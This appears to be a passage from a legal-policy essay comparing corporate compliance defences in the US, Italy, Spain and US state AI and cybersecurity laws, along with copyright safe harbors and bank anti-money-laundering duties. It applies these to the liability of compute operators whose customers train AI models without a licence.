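The September 2024 version of the Department of Justice's corporate compliance guidance still guides assessments, according to Mondaq's *Despite Reduced Enforcement Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*. It added questions about the risks of artificial intelligence, as a department official explained in a speech published in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for judging programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "super intelligence". Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect from SI compliance* (2026) explains that this is the department's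 term for advanced AI. Most large cloud companies would fit that description, but a company that only rents out chips might argue that it does not.

### The March 2026 enforcement policy

On 10 March 2026 the Justice Department adopted a single corporate enforcement policy for nearly all criminal matters. Manatt's *DOJ’s First‑Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy* notes that the policy excludes antitrust cases. If a company voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates and remedies the misconduct promptly, the department will decline to prosecute unless certain aggravating circumstances exist. Companies that report themselves and cooperate fully also avoid a monitor, an outsider who supervises their reforms, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). Law360's *DOJ Declines To Charge Optometry Group Under New Policy* reported that Campus Eye Management,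 a New Jersey optometry practice, was the first healthcare company to avoid charges under the policy.

According to Particle.news' *DOJ Unifies Corporate Self-Disclosure Policy Across the Department*, companies that narrowly miss the conditions can still expect a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years and a fine 50 to 75 per cent below the bottom of the sentencing guidelines range.

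Under the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policy, a compliance programme counts mainly as part of remediation. Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes requirements that include analysing the root cause of the misconduct and having an effective programme suited to the company's risks. Mondaq reports that a Justice Department official told a conference in March 2026 that improvements should begin as soon as the facts emerge and the company understands the cause, rather than alongside settlement talks.

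A company can therefore avoid prosecution despite having a poor programme at the time of the offence, if it reports promptly and builds a better one. If a good programme fails to detect the offence, the company has nothing to report and may first hear about it from an investigator. A good programme is still valuable because it makes the company more likely to find the offence in time. But the policy rewards a company's response to a crime far more directly than its efforts to prevent one, whereas a British court considering adequate procedures would give more weight to prevention.

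### What an effective programme requires at sentencing

If the company is convicted, the judge turns to guidelines written by the Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch. Judges must consider the guidelines but don't have to follow them. Guideline §8B2.1, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), defines an effective programme. The company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promote a culture of obeying the law, which requires at least the following:

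1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands and oversees the programme, a senior manager has overall responsibility for it, and whoever runs it from day to day has adequate resources and direct access to the board or one of its committees.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a known history of misconduct out of positions of substantial authority.
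4. It trains its directors, managers and employees and, where appropriate, its agents.
5. It monitors and audits for crime, evaluates the programme periodically, and lets people report concerns without fear of retaliation.
6. It rewards compliance and disciplines both offenders and those who failed to take reasonable steps to stop them.
7. After detecting a crime, it responds appropriately and acts to prevent another.

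The company must also assess its risks periodically and adjust each of these measures accordingly. A small company can meet the requirements less formally, for example by training people in staff meetings. Failing to follow industry practice or an applicable regulation counts against any company, so a regulator that sets standards for an industry also affects which compliance programs count as effective there.

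Unlike the six British principles, the seven items are compulsory for a company that wants the credit. They still depend on words such as "reasonable" and "adequate", and a judge applies them after the programme has failed at least once. Under the guideline, however, failing to prevent or detect the offence in question does not necessarily make a programme ineffective.

### Working out the fine

The judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three figures: an amount from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence, the company's gain, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then works out a culpability score, which starts at 5 for every company. The judge adds points if, for example, managers took part in the crime or the company obstructed the investigation, and subtracts 3 points under guideline §8C2.5 if the company had an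 effective programme. Each score has a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which are applied to the base fine to give the range for the fine.

At a culpability score of 5, the multipliers are 1.0 and 2.0, so a base fine of $50 million gives a range of $50 million to $100 million. An effective programme lowers the score to 2, where the multipliers are 0.4 and 0.8. This reduces both ends of the range by 60 per cent, giving $20 million to $40 million.

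That $50 million was the table's figure for an offence at level 34. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines, Policy Statements, and Official Commentary* (2026) raised it to $70 million for offences committed from 1 November 2026, to adjust for inflation. The same offence now has a range of $70 million to $140 million, and the three points reduce it to $28 million to $56 million.

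Cooperation and self-reporting also lower the score, and companies may not expect how they interact with the programme credit. The table assumes the $50 million base and no other adjustments.

| What the company did | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 5 | $50m–$100m |
| Cooperated and accepted responsibility | 3 | $30m–$60m |
| Had an effective programme | 2 | $20m–$40m |
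| Had an effective programme, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $2.5m–$10m |
| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $2.5m–$10m |
| Did all of these and had an effective programme | −3 | $2.5m–$10m |

The lowest range applies to every score of 0 or less, so a company in this position that reports itself gets no further reduction in the range for its programme. The judge may still consider the negative score when choosing a fine within the range. For a company that cooperates but didn't report itself, the programme is worth at least $27.5 million. The credit matters most to a company that had a good programme but didn't report itself first.

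The formula excludes environmental offences, most food and drug offences, and import and export offences. Judges set fines for these under general statutory factors. The import and export exclusion matters for compute operators because export control is the existing law closest to an AI licensing regime, and it has its own penalties.

### What bars the reduction

A company loses the three points if it learns of the offence and unreasonably delays telling the authorities, but it is allowed time for an internal investigation first.

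A company also normally loses compliance credit if a senior executive, someone who runs the compliance programme or the head of a unit with at least 200 employees took part in the offence, condoned it or was "willfully ignorant" of it. The involvement of a less senior employee with substantial authority, such as a sales manager, creates a presumption that the programme was ineffective, which the company can try to rebut. In a company with fewer than 200 employees, even a senior executive's involvement creates only this presumption.

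A manager is willfully ignorant if he or she knows of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate, but doesn't investigate. In the running example, an engineer's warning to the sales manager that the chips appeared to be training a model would probably meet this test, while unopened usage data probably wouldn't.

The bar and the presumption do not apply if a company meets four conditions. The head of the programme must report directly to the board or a committee of it, the programme must have detected the offence before outsiders did or were likely to, the company must have reported the offence promptly, and nobody running the programme can have been involved. A company that meets the second and third conditions will often also qualify for the larger credit for self-reporting, so the exception may add little.

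### Thirteen companies in 34 years

Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organisations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and Grilli and colleagues found that 11 of them received the reduction. More than half of the 4,946 could not have received it because the judge never applied the fine formula. Among the 2,421 organisations to which the formula was applied, about one in 220 received the reduction.

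It has not risen much since. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Organizational Offenders* shows no reductions among 35 organisations in fiscal year 2022, and its *Sentenced Organizations* for 2023 shows one among 45. The Commission's *Culpability Factors Applied to Determine Fines Imposed on Sentenced Organizations* shows none among 31 in 2024, and the 2025 edition of *Sentenced Organizations* shows one among 36. That brings the total to 13 reductions among 2,568 organisations under the formula, or among 5,348 organisations sentenced.

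Over the first 30 years, 89.6 per cent of sentenced organisations had no compliance programme to claim credit for, and 70.4 per cent had fewer than 50 employees. In a company that small, the owner is often close to the offence. Judges raised the culpability score in 58.3 per cent of the cases under the formula because managers took part in or tolerated the offence, and the same conduct can bar the credit. Until 2004, a senior manager's involvement automatically ruled out the credit, and for larger companies it did so until 2010.

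The lack of a compliance programme may explain less of why companies have gone without the credit in recent years. In fiscal year 2021, 58 per cent of sentenced organisations reported having a programme. But the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* lists all 35 companies that went without the credit in 2025 as having had none. The figures cover different groups, since the first includes offences outside the formula, so it is hard to tell whether judges now reject many programmes or seldom see them.

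Selection is a more basic problem, because companies with good programmes never appear in the Commission's data if prosecutors decline to charge them or settle with them. The Commission collects no data on deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements. Grilli and colleagues think the low count supports a "fair inference" that the authorities use other remedies against companies with effective programmes.

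The inference is plausible, but the count alone can't support it. Suppose that 1,000 companies commit crimes, 100 of them have effective programmes, and prosecutors convict two of those 100 and half of the other 900. Two of the 452 convicted companies, or 0.4 per cent, would have effective programmes. Now suppose that only four of the 1,000 have effective programmes and prosecutors convict half of all companies regardless. Two of the 500 convicted companies, again 0.4 per cent, would have effective programmes. An effective programme helps a company greatly at the charging stage in the first case and not at all in the second. Telling the two cases apart would require knowing how good the programmes were at companies that prosecutors investigated but did not convict.

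The review also suggests that lacking an effective programme may contribute to prosecution, because so few convicted organisations had one. This inference has a similar weakness, because small companies seldom have formal compliance programmes, whether or not they break the law. The review does not compare convicted companies with similar ones that were not prosecuted.

The first 11 recipients may not have had the best compliance programmes in America. Ten were private and six had fewer than 50 employees. None had reported itself, and seven had their scores raised for involvement in or tolerance of crime. One possible explanation is that large companies with well-funded compliance departments mostly settle before conviction, but 11 cases are too few to establish this. Other companies can't copy the recipients' programmes because the court reports don't describe them in enough detail.

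### Discretion compared with a statutory defence

American companies have more detailed guidance than British ones on what prosecutors want from a compliance programme, including a long list of questions, seven compulsory elements and a formula that puts a dollar value on an effective programme. They are less certain that a programme will help them, because no company has a right to compliance credit at the charging stage. A British company must prove its defence, but it can insist that a jury hear it. An American company that fails to persuade the prosecutor can go to trial, but its programme is not a defence to the charge. Prosecutors therefore have a great deal of bargaining power, and companies have a strong reason to settle.

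Discretion also changes with the government. By October 2026, the Trump administration had ended or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases, including criminal investigations and settlements reached under President Biden, according to a count by the consumer group Public Citizen (Jaeger, 2026, *Trump administration has dropped or reversed 205 corporate enforcement cases*). The total does not show why each case ended, and some may have been weak. But when cases end for reasons unrelated to compliance, a company that spent heavily on its programme fares no better than one that spent nothing. That same month, the head of the department's Criminal Division was urging boards to give compliance ample resources (Appel, 2026, *ECI-CW TPRM 2026*). A finance director could reasonably be unsure whether to plan around that advice or the dropped cases.

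In exchange, discretion allows partial credit. A company that meets only some of the guideline's conditions loses the three points, but the judge can still consider its efforts when choosing a fine within the range. A prosecutor can also attach conditions to a settlement, such as requiring the operator in the running example to start reading its meters.

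## Defences tied to a prescribed or certified programme

A British jury decides whether a company's procedures were adequate, and an American prosecutor decides how much credit a programme deserves. Some legislatures have tried to give companies more certainty. Italy wrote the contents of the programme into its statute in 2001, and several American states have tied the defence for technology companies to a standard that another body publishes.

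### Italy's organisational models

Italy's Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable for listed crimes that its managers or staff commit in its interest or to its advantage. The liability is formally administrative, although criminal courts decide the cases. A company is not liable if, before the offence, it had adopted and effectively implemented an "organisational model" suitable for preventing that type of crime. In its 2022 evaluation of how Italy enforces the international convention against bribing foreign officials, the OECD described such a model as essentially a corporate compliance programme.

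According to the text in Kenvue's *Testo del D.Lgs. 231/2001*, the model must:

- identify the activities in which someone could commit an offence;
- set protocols for how the company makes and carries out decisions in those areas;
- manage money in ways that can prevent offences;
- oblige people to keep the model's supervisory body informed;
- discipline those who break the model's rules.

An Italian company therefore knows which subjects its model has to cover. The decree doesn't say how many signatures a payment needs or how closely to check an agent, so the company has to decide, and a judge may later disagree.

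The burden of proof depends on who committed the offence. If it was a junior employee, the prosecutor must show that the company failed to implement an effective programme, according to the National Law Review. If it was a senior manager, the decree appears to put the burden on the company. According to the law firm Willkie, the company must then prove that it had implemented a suitable model and given a supervisory body independent powers to oversee it, that the offender dishonestly evaded the model, and that the body did not neglect its supervision. The burden presumably differs because a senior manager's crime looks more like company policy than a junior employee's does.

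The requirement of fraudulent evasion distinguishes getting around a control by deception from ignoring it. If a model requires two signatures on every large payment, a finance director who forges the second has evaded the model by fraud. A director who pays with one signature has only broken the rule, and if the payment goes through, that suggests nobody was enforcing it.

Even a successful defence doesn't let the company keep the money, because the court can still confiscate the profit from the crime.

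### The Impregilo litigation

The leading case on what makes a model suitable took almost 20 years. Prosecutors accused the chairman and chief executive of Impregilo, a construction company, of misleading the stock market through press releases in 2002 and 2003. Fusco and Paliero (2022), one of whom prosecuted the company at its first trial, reproduce the charges. One charge concerned an announcement that liquidating a subsidiary would roughly break even, which prosecutors said was untrue. The case against the two men ended because the time limit expired, but the case against the company continued.

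Impregilo's written controls were respectable. They required at least two people to take part in any risky activity and put price-sensitive press releases through a four-stage procedure. The company's model followed guidelines from Confindustria, Italy's main industry federation, and the decree allows companies to base their models on trade-association codes that the Ministry of Justice has approved. But the chairman and chief executive were responsible for issuing the press releases, and prosecutors said the two changed the text before it went out.

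A judge in Milan acquitted Impregilo because of its model, and the appeal court agreed in March 2012. In December 2013 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, overturned that decision. According to Financier Worldwide's *Organisational models*, the court held that breaking a model's rules is not in itself fraudulent evasion, and that a supervisory body needs a real ability to act. Impregilo's supervisory body was a single compliance officer who reported directly to the chairman, one of the two men accused.

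The Milan appeal court reheard the case and acquitted Impregilo again in December 2014. The prosecution appealed once more, arguing that a private federation's guidelines could not settle whether the model was adequate, and that the executives had altered a text without further deception. The Court of Cassation heard the appeal in November 2021 and ruled for the company in a judgment published in June 2022.

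*Sentenza Impregilo* (Borgobello, 2022) sets out the court's reasoning. The prosecution must prove "organisational fault", even when a senior manager committed the crime, and the crime itself doesn't prove it. The judge must decide whether the company could have foreseen the offence at the time, and whether a better model would have prevented it. Following a trade association's guidelines does not guarantee that a model is adequate, because it has to fit the particular company. However, a judge who finds fault with a company that followed them must give fuller reasons.

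The court accepted that the supervisory body was weak but acquitted the company because this weakness had not caused the offence. It reasoned that no supervisory body could be expected to vet every statement by a chairman or chief executive, because the body would then be helping to run the company. The court also found that the two men had fraudulently evaded the model by exploiting a freedom that their positions necessarily gave them.

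The causation test protects companies well against hindsight. A company doesn't lose its defence over a defect that made no difference, and the prosecution can't win merely by naming a control that would have been impractical. The finding on fraud is less convincing, because the executives seem to have done nothing more than break the procedure, which the same court had said in 2013 was not enough. The ruling also sets a low standard for a model when the main risk comes from the most powerful people in the company.

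The operator in the running example would probably fail the causation test, because reading its own usage data would have exposed the training run.

The decree's wording does not yet reflect the 2022 judgment. *Relazione conclusiva* (2026), the final report of a Ministry of Justice working group, still describes the original rule for senior managers' crimes as a reversal of the burden of proof. The group proposes making organisational fault an element of the offence. Its coordinator, Giorgio Fidelbo, presided over the panel that decided Impregilo in 2022. Under the proposal, a judge who convicts a company whose model follows recognised good practice would have to explain specifically what was wrong with the model. The text was still a draft when Assonime, an association of Italian companies, commented on it in *Il progetto di riforma del D.lgs. 231/2001 del Ministero della Giustizia* (2026).

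### How often the Italian defence succeeds

The defence has rarely succeeded, though nobody appears to have published a complete count. The OECD knew of one success by 2011. When it asked again for its 2022 evaluation, the Italian authorities could name only one more, in which a Catania court acquitted a company of manslaughter in 2016 after a fatal railway accident. They left out Impregilo's later acquittals, so the true number is higher.

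The defence failed in three foreign bribery cases. In one, the courts found that the model existed only "on paper". In another, the trial court found poor checks on contracts with intermediaries, though an appeal court later acquitted the company on other grounds. The third company had adopted its model only after the offence.

Assonime writes that the exemption went largely unapplied for about two decades because judges tended to infer from the crime that the model was inadequate. Assonime speaks for companies and has a reason to describe the old case law as harsh, but the OECD, which wants Italy to punish companies more severely, also found few successful uses of the defence. Assonime thinks the judges' approach changed with the 2022 judgment. A later case gives that view some support. In April 2024 a Milan court acquitted a company accused over false corporate statements after finding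 that the defendants had fraudulently evaded a suitable model (QuotidianoPiù, 2024).

The defence's success rate is hard to calculate because few cases are brought against companies. Milan's prosecutors registered only 38 companies under the decree in 2015, 46 in 2016 and 29 in 2017 (Bernasconi 2021). Most foreign bribery cases ended in a negotiated sentence without any analysis of the company's model. Companies had little to gain from a long trial because the highest basic fine for foreign bribery was about €1.24 million, and adopting a model after the offence could cut the fine by a third to a half.

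The list of required contents has not made outcomes predictable either. Confindustria (2025) complains that judges have almost unlimited discretion over models and that even neighbouring courts apply different standards. *L'impatto del d.lgs. 231/2001 sul sistema concreto d'azione delle imprese italiane* (Catino, Rocchi and Verzelloni, 2022), a study of 12 companies with 30 interviews, identifies one cause, which is that a company gets no official feedback on its model until prosecutors bring a case. The US Commerce Department's proposed exemption for cloud providers would avoid this by having the government review the programme first.

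A defence also covers only the liability it was written for. Assonime describes how the Milan court used an anti-mafia law to place fashion companies under judicial administration. The companies had failed to check contractors and subcontractors who exploited their workers, and the court treated this failure as negligently helping the exploitation, even though the companies had not fully known about it. Cloud companies that sell through resellers might face similar claims from several sources.

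### Spain and the value of a certificate

Article 31 bis of Spain's criminal code also lets a company escape criminal liability through an organisational model. Spain's public prosecution service, the Fiscalía General del Estado (2016), interpreted the article in a circular after a 2015 reform added detailed rules on these models. According to the advisory firm Auren (2016), the code has separate but substantially identical exemptions for offences by managers and by subordinates. Courts must take the company's nature and size into account. "Subordinates" can include self-employed people, subcontracted workers and employees of subsidiaries if they fall within the company's sphere of control.

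Many companies ask an outside auditor to certify their programmes. The best-known standard, ISO 37001, is international and covers anti-bribery management systems. Spain has a broader national standard, UNE 19601, which covers criminal compliance. AENOR, which sells certification, says that a UNE 19601 certificate may reduce or remove criminal liability. It also reports that the prosecutors' circular treats certificates as an "additional element" in assessing a compliance model. This second statement is much weaker, and it is the one a company should rely on when deciding whether to buy a certificate.

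A certificate is therefore evidence but not proof. The British government takes the same position on outside certification in its guidance, and the Italian judgment on Confindustria's guidelines is close to it. An Italian judge could still find a certified model unsuitable, but might have to explain why more carefully.

This seems right, because an auditor checks whether a management system met a general standard at the time of the audit, while a court decides whether the company had a suitable control against a particular crime on a particular day, perhaps two years after the audit. A certificate can also cover the wrong risk. An ISO 37001 certificate is evidence of how an operator prevents bribery, but it is almost no evidence of how the operator detects unlicensed training.

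### American laws that refer to published frameworks

Ohio was the first American state to offer companies a defence for adopting recognised cybersecurity practices, according to LexisNexis' *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*. The defence has been available since November 2018 and covers tort claims alleging that a company's lack of reasonable security controls caused a data breach. To qualify under Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354*, the company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. The 2026 code has the same wording, according to Counsel Stack's *Ohio § 1354.02*.

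A defence of this kind can help even where the claimant must prove negligence. A company that conformed to the framework would win even if a jury thought that a careful company would have done more. In practice the defence is less certain, because the company must prove that its programme "reasonably" conformed. Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* warns that this may be difficult, since many of the frameworks, including frameworks from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have no standard certification process.

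NIST also publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, refers to the framework's supplement on generative AI. DLA Piper (2025) describes this as a safe harbor under which a company sued by the state's attorney general is not liable if it substantially complies with the supplement or another recognised framework.

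The statute may be narrower than that. The clause that DLA Piper quotes ends with the words "an internal review process", which have no grammatical function if compliance alone is enough, but make sense if the company must both comply with a framework and discover the violation through an internal review. On this reading, a company with a well-written risk policy would not be protected unless it found the violation itself. A court would have to decide which reading is correct.

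Colorado went further than Texas but then replaced its law. Its 2024 AI act required companies to use reasonable care when AI systems helped to make important decisions about consumers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act had taken effect, so no court applied the provision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the replacement will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

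The new Colorado law drops the duty of care, the required risk-management programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Losing the defences matters less because the law also removes much of the liability they guarded against. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the rewrite removed important safety and testing requirements. Because the defences were dropped, Colorado offers no evidence about whether a framework-based defence makes companies more careful.

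### Guidance as a test for immunity

A published framework gives companies a starting point and saves legislators from writing technical rules that soon go out of date. *Section 1354.03* of the Ohio Revised Code requires conformity to the "current version" of a framework, and Texas similarly refers to the most recent version. The drawback is that a standards body can change who escapes liability by revising a document, without a vote in the legislature. Companies then have a reason to lobby for a looser framework, which they would not have if the framework were only advisory.

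NIST's AI framework is also a poor fit for deciding liability. It helps managers to assess their own risks and set priorities, and two competent companies can follow it and end up with quite different controls. That flexibility is useful for management, but it also lets a company choose the easiest version and then argue in court that it complied. A detailed checklist could settle such arguments, but companies would then have little reason to act on dangers that it omitted. Studies of symbolic compliance suggest that this is a real risk.

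Ohio's requirement that a company comply with its own programme is a partial safeguard. If the programme promises a weekly review of access logs and nobody carries it out, the company can lose its defence. But the requirement also gives the company a reason to promise as little as the framework allows.

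## Answering for customers: internet providers and banks

In most of the cases so far, the person who broke the law worked for the company that had to answer for it, as Hilton's purchasing agent, Ultra's senior executive and Impregilo's chairman did. The customer in the running example was acting for itself when it rented chips, lied about why it wanted them and kept the model. Copyright law and banking law are closer precedents than bribery law, because both deal with companies whose customers may use an ordinary service to break the law.

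### Agents and customers

Under the UK Bribery Act, a company answers only for associated persons, meaning those who perform services for it. According to the *Bribery Act 2010 Explanatory Notes* (2010), which the government published alongside the Act, whether someone is associated depends on what they were doing at the time rather than on their general position.

The case is easy if the operator's account manager helped the customer disguise the training run to keep the contract. The operator would then be in much the same position as a company whose salesman paid a bribe.

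The reseller is harder to classify. It bought computing time in bulk and resold it for its own profit, as a customer would. But it also collected the end customer's papers and passed them to the operator, which looks like a service. A court that focused on each activity could treat the reseller as associated with the operator when it collected papers but not when it sold computing time. This would matter if the reseller had forged the papers. In the example, it passed on genuine papers in good faith, so it committed no offence for which the operator could answer.

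The customer fails the test on any reading, because it bought a service from the operator rather than performing one. It also did not intend to benefit the operator, which earned the same rent an honest customer would have paid.

Parliament could write a new offence that covered anyone who used an operator's chips, and drop the requirement of benefit. That would keep the adequate-procedures defence but remove the usual justification for the liability. A company chooses its agents, instructs them, pays them and profits from what they do, so it seems fair to make it answer for their bribes. An operator does not instruct its customers, so the argument for holding it liable has to be that it is well placed to notice and stop an unlicensed run. That is a reasonable basis for regulating operators but a weaker one for blaming them.

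Britain's tax offence suggests a compromise. When a bank's client evades tax, the bank commits the offence only if one of its associated persons criminally helps. A compute version would apply to an operator whose engineer knowingly helped an unlicensed developer. It would not cover the running example, in which the customer deceived everyone.

The useful procedures differ as well. Training staff and threatening them with dismissal can prevent bribery, but an operator can't train or dismiss its customers. It can only check them beforehand, monitor how they use the chips, and cut off their access.

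### The copyright safe harbor

In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), partly to settle who should pay when internet users copied music and films illegally. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the Act as a compromise between copyright owners, who feared mass copying, and technology companies, who feared liability for it. Section 512 of the copyright code protects providers that meet certain conditions from paying damages for their users' infringement.

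The conditions depend on the service. A company that stores users' files must remove infringing material promptly once it knows about it or receives a valid notice from the copyright owner. A broadband company that only carries data has no stored files to remove, so it has fewer obligations. Under GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, both must also have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy of ending repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell their subscribers about the policy.

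Cox Communications, a broadband company with about 4.5 million subscribers at the time, tested how little a provider could do and still qualify for a safe harbor. *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018), a federal appeals decision from the Fourth Circuit, describes Cox's thirteen-strike policy. Cox ignored the first notice about a subscriber and emailed the subscriber a warning after each of the next six. After the eighth and ninth, the subscriber had to click past a warning page. After the tenth, eleventh and twelfth, the subscriber had to phone a technician, who gave a warning and restored the service. Cox considered closing the account only after the thirteenth. It also capped the number of notices it would process from each copyright owner in a day, and reset every subscriber's count after six months.

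Cox lost because its staff did not follow even its own lenient policy. The judges accepted that providers need flexibility and did not rule against Cox for the leniency itself. Until September 2012, Cox reconnected every subscriber it had cut off for infringement. The manager of the team responsible called this an "unwritten semi-policy" and told a colleague that once Cox had terminated a customer, it had met its obligation and could start over.

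Cox then stopped the automatic reconnections, but it also nearly stopped terminating subscribers. Terminations fell from an average of 15.5 a month to less than one. Over the next two years Cox terminated 21 subscribers, at least 17 of whom had paid late or used too much bandwidth, for which Cox allowed only three strikes. In the same period it issued more than 500,000 warnings and temporary suspensions for alleged infringement. One manager did not terminate a subscriber who had already received a final warning, and noted that the customer paid more than $400 a month.

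Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" was someone whom courts had repeatedly found liable, but the judges held that the term covers anyone who infringes more than once. Cox also called its failures occasional lapses, but it had the burden of proof and could not point to one subscriber it had cut off for infringing again after a final warning. The court therefore upheld the trial judge's decision to deny Cox the safe harbor without sending the question to a jury.

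The judges compared Cox's own policy with its termination figures and its emails. This was a good test of paper compliance and fairly simple to apply, because they did not have to design a better policy. A compute operator that promised to cut off unlicensed developers would need to keep similar figures, and one that had never cut anyone off would have to explain why.

### Cox v. Sony and the missing liability

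Losing the safe harbor did not make Cox liable. The same appeals court threw out a $25 million jury award against it and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had told jurors they could find against Cox if it merely should have known about the infringement.

Sony and other music companies brought a larger case in 2018. Their agent had sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years. In that time Cox had closed 32 accounts for infringement and hundreds of thousands for non-payment. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement that the notices identified. If that figure is right, the small number of accounts closed for infringement is weaker evidence of a sham than it looks. The jury still awarded the companies $1 billion, or about $100,000 for each of 10,017 works.

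On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse the lower court's ruling. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service for that purpose. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing either that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. A provider is not liable merely because it knew about the infringement and continued to serve the subscriber.

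Sony objected that this made the safe harbor pointless, because Congress was unlikely to have offered protection from a liability that did not exist. Thomas answered that the DMCA creates defences, not liability. That is true of the text, but it leaves almost no liability for the safe harbor to protect against. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, pointed out that the safe harbor doesn't help with either of the two remaining kinds of liability, since a provider that promotes piracy can hardly claim to have reasonably implemented a policy against it. Cox's lawyer conceded that the safe harbor would do nothing in future. Sotomayor gave the example of a customer who tells a new provider that his last one cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider can sell him a connection without risk.

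*Getting Online Copyright Right* (Cotropia and Gibson, 2026) argues that the majority's decision mischaracterised earlier cases and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent". *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says the decision appears to reject an older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Congressional Research Service's options for Congress include restoring something like that test and making the safe harbor's requirements compulsory in some cases.

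A safe harbor gives a company a reason to meet its conditions only to the extent that the company would otherwise face liability. Before the decision, a provider that ignored its own policy risked a billion-dollar verdict. Now it risks very little, although the wording of section 512 has not changed. Some providers may keep their policies anyway, out of habit or to protect their reputations, and the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress monitor whether they do.

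Legislators who want a safe harbor for compute operators must therefore first create the liability expressly. Rented chips have many lawful uses, and the operator in the running example encouraged nobody to break the law. If courts applied Thomas's reasoning, the operator would escape liability even if it had read its meters and knew about the training run. The decision covers only copyright, but Thomas also observed that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so expressly, and a court could apply that point to compute.

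### Banks and the duty to have a programme

The Bank Secrecy Act requires every American bank to run a compliance programme against money laundering. A bank without an adequate programme breaks the law even if it has no criminal customers. The *Statement of Facts* that TD Bank agreed with US prosecutors in 2024 lists five required parts: internal policies and controls, a responsible officer, staff training, independent audits, and continuing checks on customers according to their risk. Banks must also report suspicious activity and cash transactions of more than $10,000.

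TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had much of this on paper, including a qualified officer, written policies and some working controls. But its automated monitoring system left out all domestic electronic transfers made through the main clearing network, most cheques and many other kinds of transaction. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank failed to monitor about $18.3 trillion of transactions between January 2018 and April 2024, or 92 per cent of its transaction volume. Executives insisted that budgets stay flat from year to year, and the bank added no new monitoring scenarios between 2014 and late 2022. In 2018 its internal auditors found that the scenarios for high-risk countries used an outdated list, an error very like Ultra's obsolete threshold.

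The bank and its American parent company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2024. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working programme, as the deputy attorney general explained in *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank’s Guilty Plea*. The Justice Department had never before sought the maximum. It counted every day from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023, which comes to 3,591 days. It then took off 20 per cent for partial cooperation and reform, and about $2 million for bonuses that the bank had recovered from its executives:

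3,591 × $500,000 × 0.8 − $2 million ≈ $1.43 billion

That is the criminal fine, and its calculation does not depend on how much money criminals laundered. The bank also forfeited $452 million, bringing the Justice Department's total to $1.89 billion. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, announced its own penalty of $1.3 billion, and Fortune (2024) put the combined cost of all the settlements at $3.1 billion. The OCC (2024), which regulates national banks, also restricted TD Bank's growth, a punishment that even a rich bank cannot settle with money.

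The case involved crimes by customers and by employees, and prosecutors treated them differently. One customer, Da Ying Sze, moved more than $470 million through the bank, sometimes depositing over $1 million in cash in a single day. He gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000, and the bank left his name out of over 500 reports that should have identified him. Separately, five employees helped a network move about $39 million to Colombia by opening accounts and issuing dozens of cash cards. In *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*, Argentieri said the bank also pleaded guilty to a money-laundering charge because these employees had helped the network. Roughly speaking, the bank answered for its employees' crime as its own and for its customers' crimes through its defective programme and false reports.

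Prosecutors still had to prove that the bank's failure was wilful, and they could do so because regulators, consultants and the bank's own auditors had warned it repeatedly. A bank whose programme had a serious gap that nobody had noticed would be much harder to convict.

In theory, a regulator can enforce such a duty before anyone launders money, but TD Bank's history is not encouraging. In 2013 regulators fined it $37.5 million for failing to promptly report about $900 million in suspicious activity. They continued to criticise its monitoring, but the bank barely changed the system for nine years. The very large penalty came only after three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts. Banks, like internet providers, respond to the penalty they expect, and TD Bank evidently did not expect a large one for most of a decade.

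### Two designs compared

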